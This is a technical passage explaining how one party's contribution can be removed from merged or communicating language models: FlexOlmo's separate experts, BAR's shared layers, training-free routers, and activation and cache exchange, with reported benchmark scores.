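Some systems combine the parties' weights in one model without adding them together. The simplest keeps each party's adapter in a separate file, which the operator can delete. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the same idea to much larger modules. It is designed for organisations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data and may later want to leave.

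It is a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The parties build it as follows:

1. Everyone starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters.
2. Each party adds a second copy of the public model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. It trains only this copy and the router's entry for it, on its own data. Everything else stays frozen, including the attention layers.
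3. The router's entry is a list of numbers, r, which the party first computes by averaging numerical representations of its documents. For a token with activation x, the expert's score is r · x plus a negative constant, which makes the router less likely to choose it over the public expert.
4. The operator places all the experts side by side and stacks their router entries as the rows of one matrix.

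No party trains on another party's changes. But because the public parts are frozen during training, each new expert learns to work with the public expert, and so indirectly with the others. The full model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

To remove A, the operator deletes A's expert and its row in the router. The other experts and rows are exactly what they would have been without A, so this is exact unlearning. Some tokens the router would have sent to A's expert now go to another expert, as they would in the reference model retrained without A.

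When Shi and colleagues removed the expert for news, performance fell on news writing and stayed largely the same on unrelated tasks. The model could still write news without that expert, since the public model alone had scored 76.0 on that test, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

This guarantee is weaker if the parties take an optional last step, which is to tune all the router's rows together on public texts that resemble their private data. B's row then depends partly on A's presence, so some of A's influence remains after A's row is deleted. To remove it, the operator can repeat the tuning without A or return to the untuned rows. Saving those rows takes almost no storage, since the whole router has only about a million numbers.

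The table compares a smaller version with four experts to other ways of using the same data. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Score | How to remove one party |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | Nothing to remove |
| Plain average of the parties' models | 39.6 | Subtract and rescale |
| FlexOlmo, untuned router | 46.7 | Delete the expert and its row |
| FlexOlmo, tuned router | 47.8 | Delete both, then tune the router again |
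| Joint training, same computing budget | 46.3 | Train again |
| Joint training, twice the budget | 51.5 | Train again |

With the same amount of training, keeping the experts separate did not reduce performance. The jointly trained model did better only with twice as much training, which let it train on all the data. Keeping the experts separate does make the model larger than a plain average, and running it takes more compute.

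Anyone who has downloaded the whole model has a separate copy of A's expert and can keep using it after A leaves. That copy may also reveal some of A's data. Shi and colleagues gave several models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and let each model try ten times to complete them. FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on them. Removing the expert should return the operator's model to about the lower rate, but it will not change copies that people have already downloaded.

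### Separate experts with shared layers

Clean removal in FlexOlmo depends on keeping the shared layers frozen. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that freezing them works badly when the training teaches a model new behaviour, such as using software tools. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 with every shared layer frozen, barely above the 19.6 before training, and 46.4 with the layers that read and produce tokens unfrozen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also required changes to the attention layers.

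The BAR method lets each party change some or all of the shared layers. The operator averages the different versions of these layers, keeps the experts separate and trains a router on examples from every party. The combined model scored 49.1 on average, compared with 50.5 for a model fully retrained on all the data.

In BAR, deleting A's expert would not remove A's share of the averaged layers or A's influence on the router. To remove A's contribution exactly, the operator would also have to average the shared layers again without A and retrain the router. This still takes much less compute than retraining everything, because the router needs only 5% of the data used for one stage of the experts' training.

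Morrison and colleagues built the model both with and without its safety expert, so the version without it can serve as the retrained reference, although they did not test removal. That version scored 74.9 on safety, compared with 94.0 for the full model, and the other six scores differed by at most 1.9 points. The original model had scored only 51.3 on safety, so even a perfect removal would leave much of the improvement in place.

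An operator can also avoid training the router. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, compute it with ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear predictions:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹H

Here λ is a small constant, and G and H are sums of statistics from each party's texts. These statistics describe the activations that reach the router and which party each text came from. To remove A, the operator deletes A's expert, subtracts A's terms from G and H, and recomputes W. For the averaged layers, the operator subtracts A's share and rescales the rest.

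Fanì and Ersoy describe this as perfect unlearning. That is right for the averaged layers if the operator has A's weights, but subtracting A's terms from the router does not remove all of A's influence. The operator computed B's statistics by running B's texts through averaged layers that included A's share, and the subtraction leaves those statistics unchanged. For an exact result, the operator has to recompute the remaining parties' statistics with the new average, or the parties have to keep the shared layers frozen from the start.

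### Exchanging activations

Agents can also send each other activations, the numbers a model computes internally, instead of text, while each keeps its own weights. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) pause B's model partway through its layers and combine its activation for the last token with the corresponding activation from A's model by adding the two, averaging them or replacing B's with A's. B's model then continues. If the two models represent information differently, a matrix trained once on general text translates between them.

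In one test, A's model read that a person was at a landmark, and B's model had to name the country. Replacing B's activation with A's worked almost as well as giving a single model both pieces of information. Across the experiments, the method improved on text messages by up to 27% with less than a quarter of the computing.

Adding activations creates the same ambiguity as adding weights, but B's operator can recover B's activation by rerunning B's unchanged model on its own prompt, without any record from A. Undoing the addition therefore takes one more pass through the model, while recovering a lost task vector may take a whole training run.

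Withdrawal also requires deleting any translation matrix and replaying the later steps, because the answers B's model has already generated may still contain A's information. Those answers may be harder to find than if A had sent text, because activations can't be searched for A's name or topic.

### Exchanging caches

A KV cache contains more information than a single activation, because it covers every token. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train a small network, the fuser, to translate one model's cache for another. If C_A and C_B are the two models' caches for the same text, B's model continues with

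C_B + F(C_B, C_A)

where F is the fuser. Both models stay frozen. The method was 3.1% to 5.4% more accurate than text messages on average and about 2.5 times as fast. When A leaves, B's operator can delete the fuser and compute C_B again.

*Think Before You Speak* (2026) takes a weighted average of the two caches without using a fuser, so the caches must have the same dimensions. This is the same arithmetic as plain weight merging, but B's operator can recompute the original cache from B's model and the text.

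As in the replay experiments, deleting only A's part of a cache is not enough to remove A's influence. Fu, Min and colleagues measured how much influence can remain in a similar case within a single model. The model answered 58.4% of questions correctly without worked examples and 63.4% with examples before each question. When they deleted the examples' cache entries just before the model answered, accuracy was still 62.3%, so about four-fifths of the benefit had passed into the question's entries.

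Compression makes partial withdrawal harder. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) describes a method that condenses the sender's whole cache into one fixed-size block of numbers. B's operator can delete the block, but has no obvious way to delete a single fact from it. To withdraw only one statement, A would need its model to produce a new block without it.

It is also hard to tell how much B gained from what A sent. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing a cache message with one the same sender had produced for a different problem. On competition mathematics, the correct message raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, while the message for a different problem raised it by 8.3. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 10.0 and 8.1 points. These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact split is uncertain.

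A drop in B's performance after A leaves therefore does not prove that B's model was using what A knew about the problem. Nor does it show that B could have managed without A. In the 8-billion-parameter test, B's model scored 10 points higher with A's message than with one it had produced itself using the same amount of computing.
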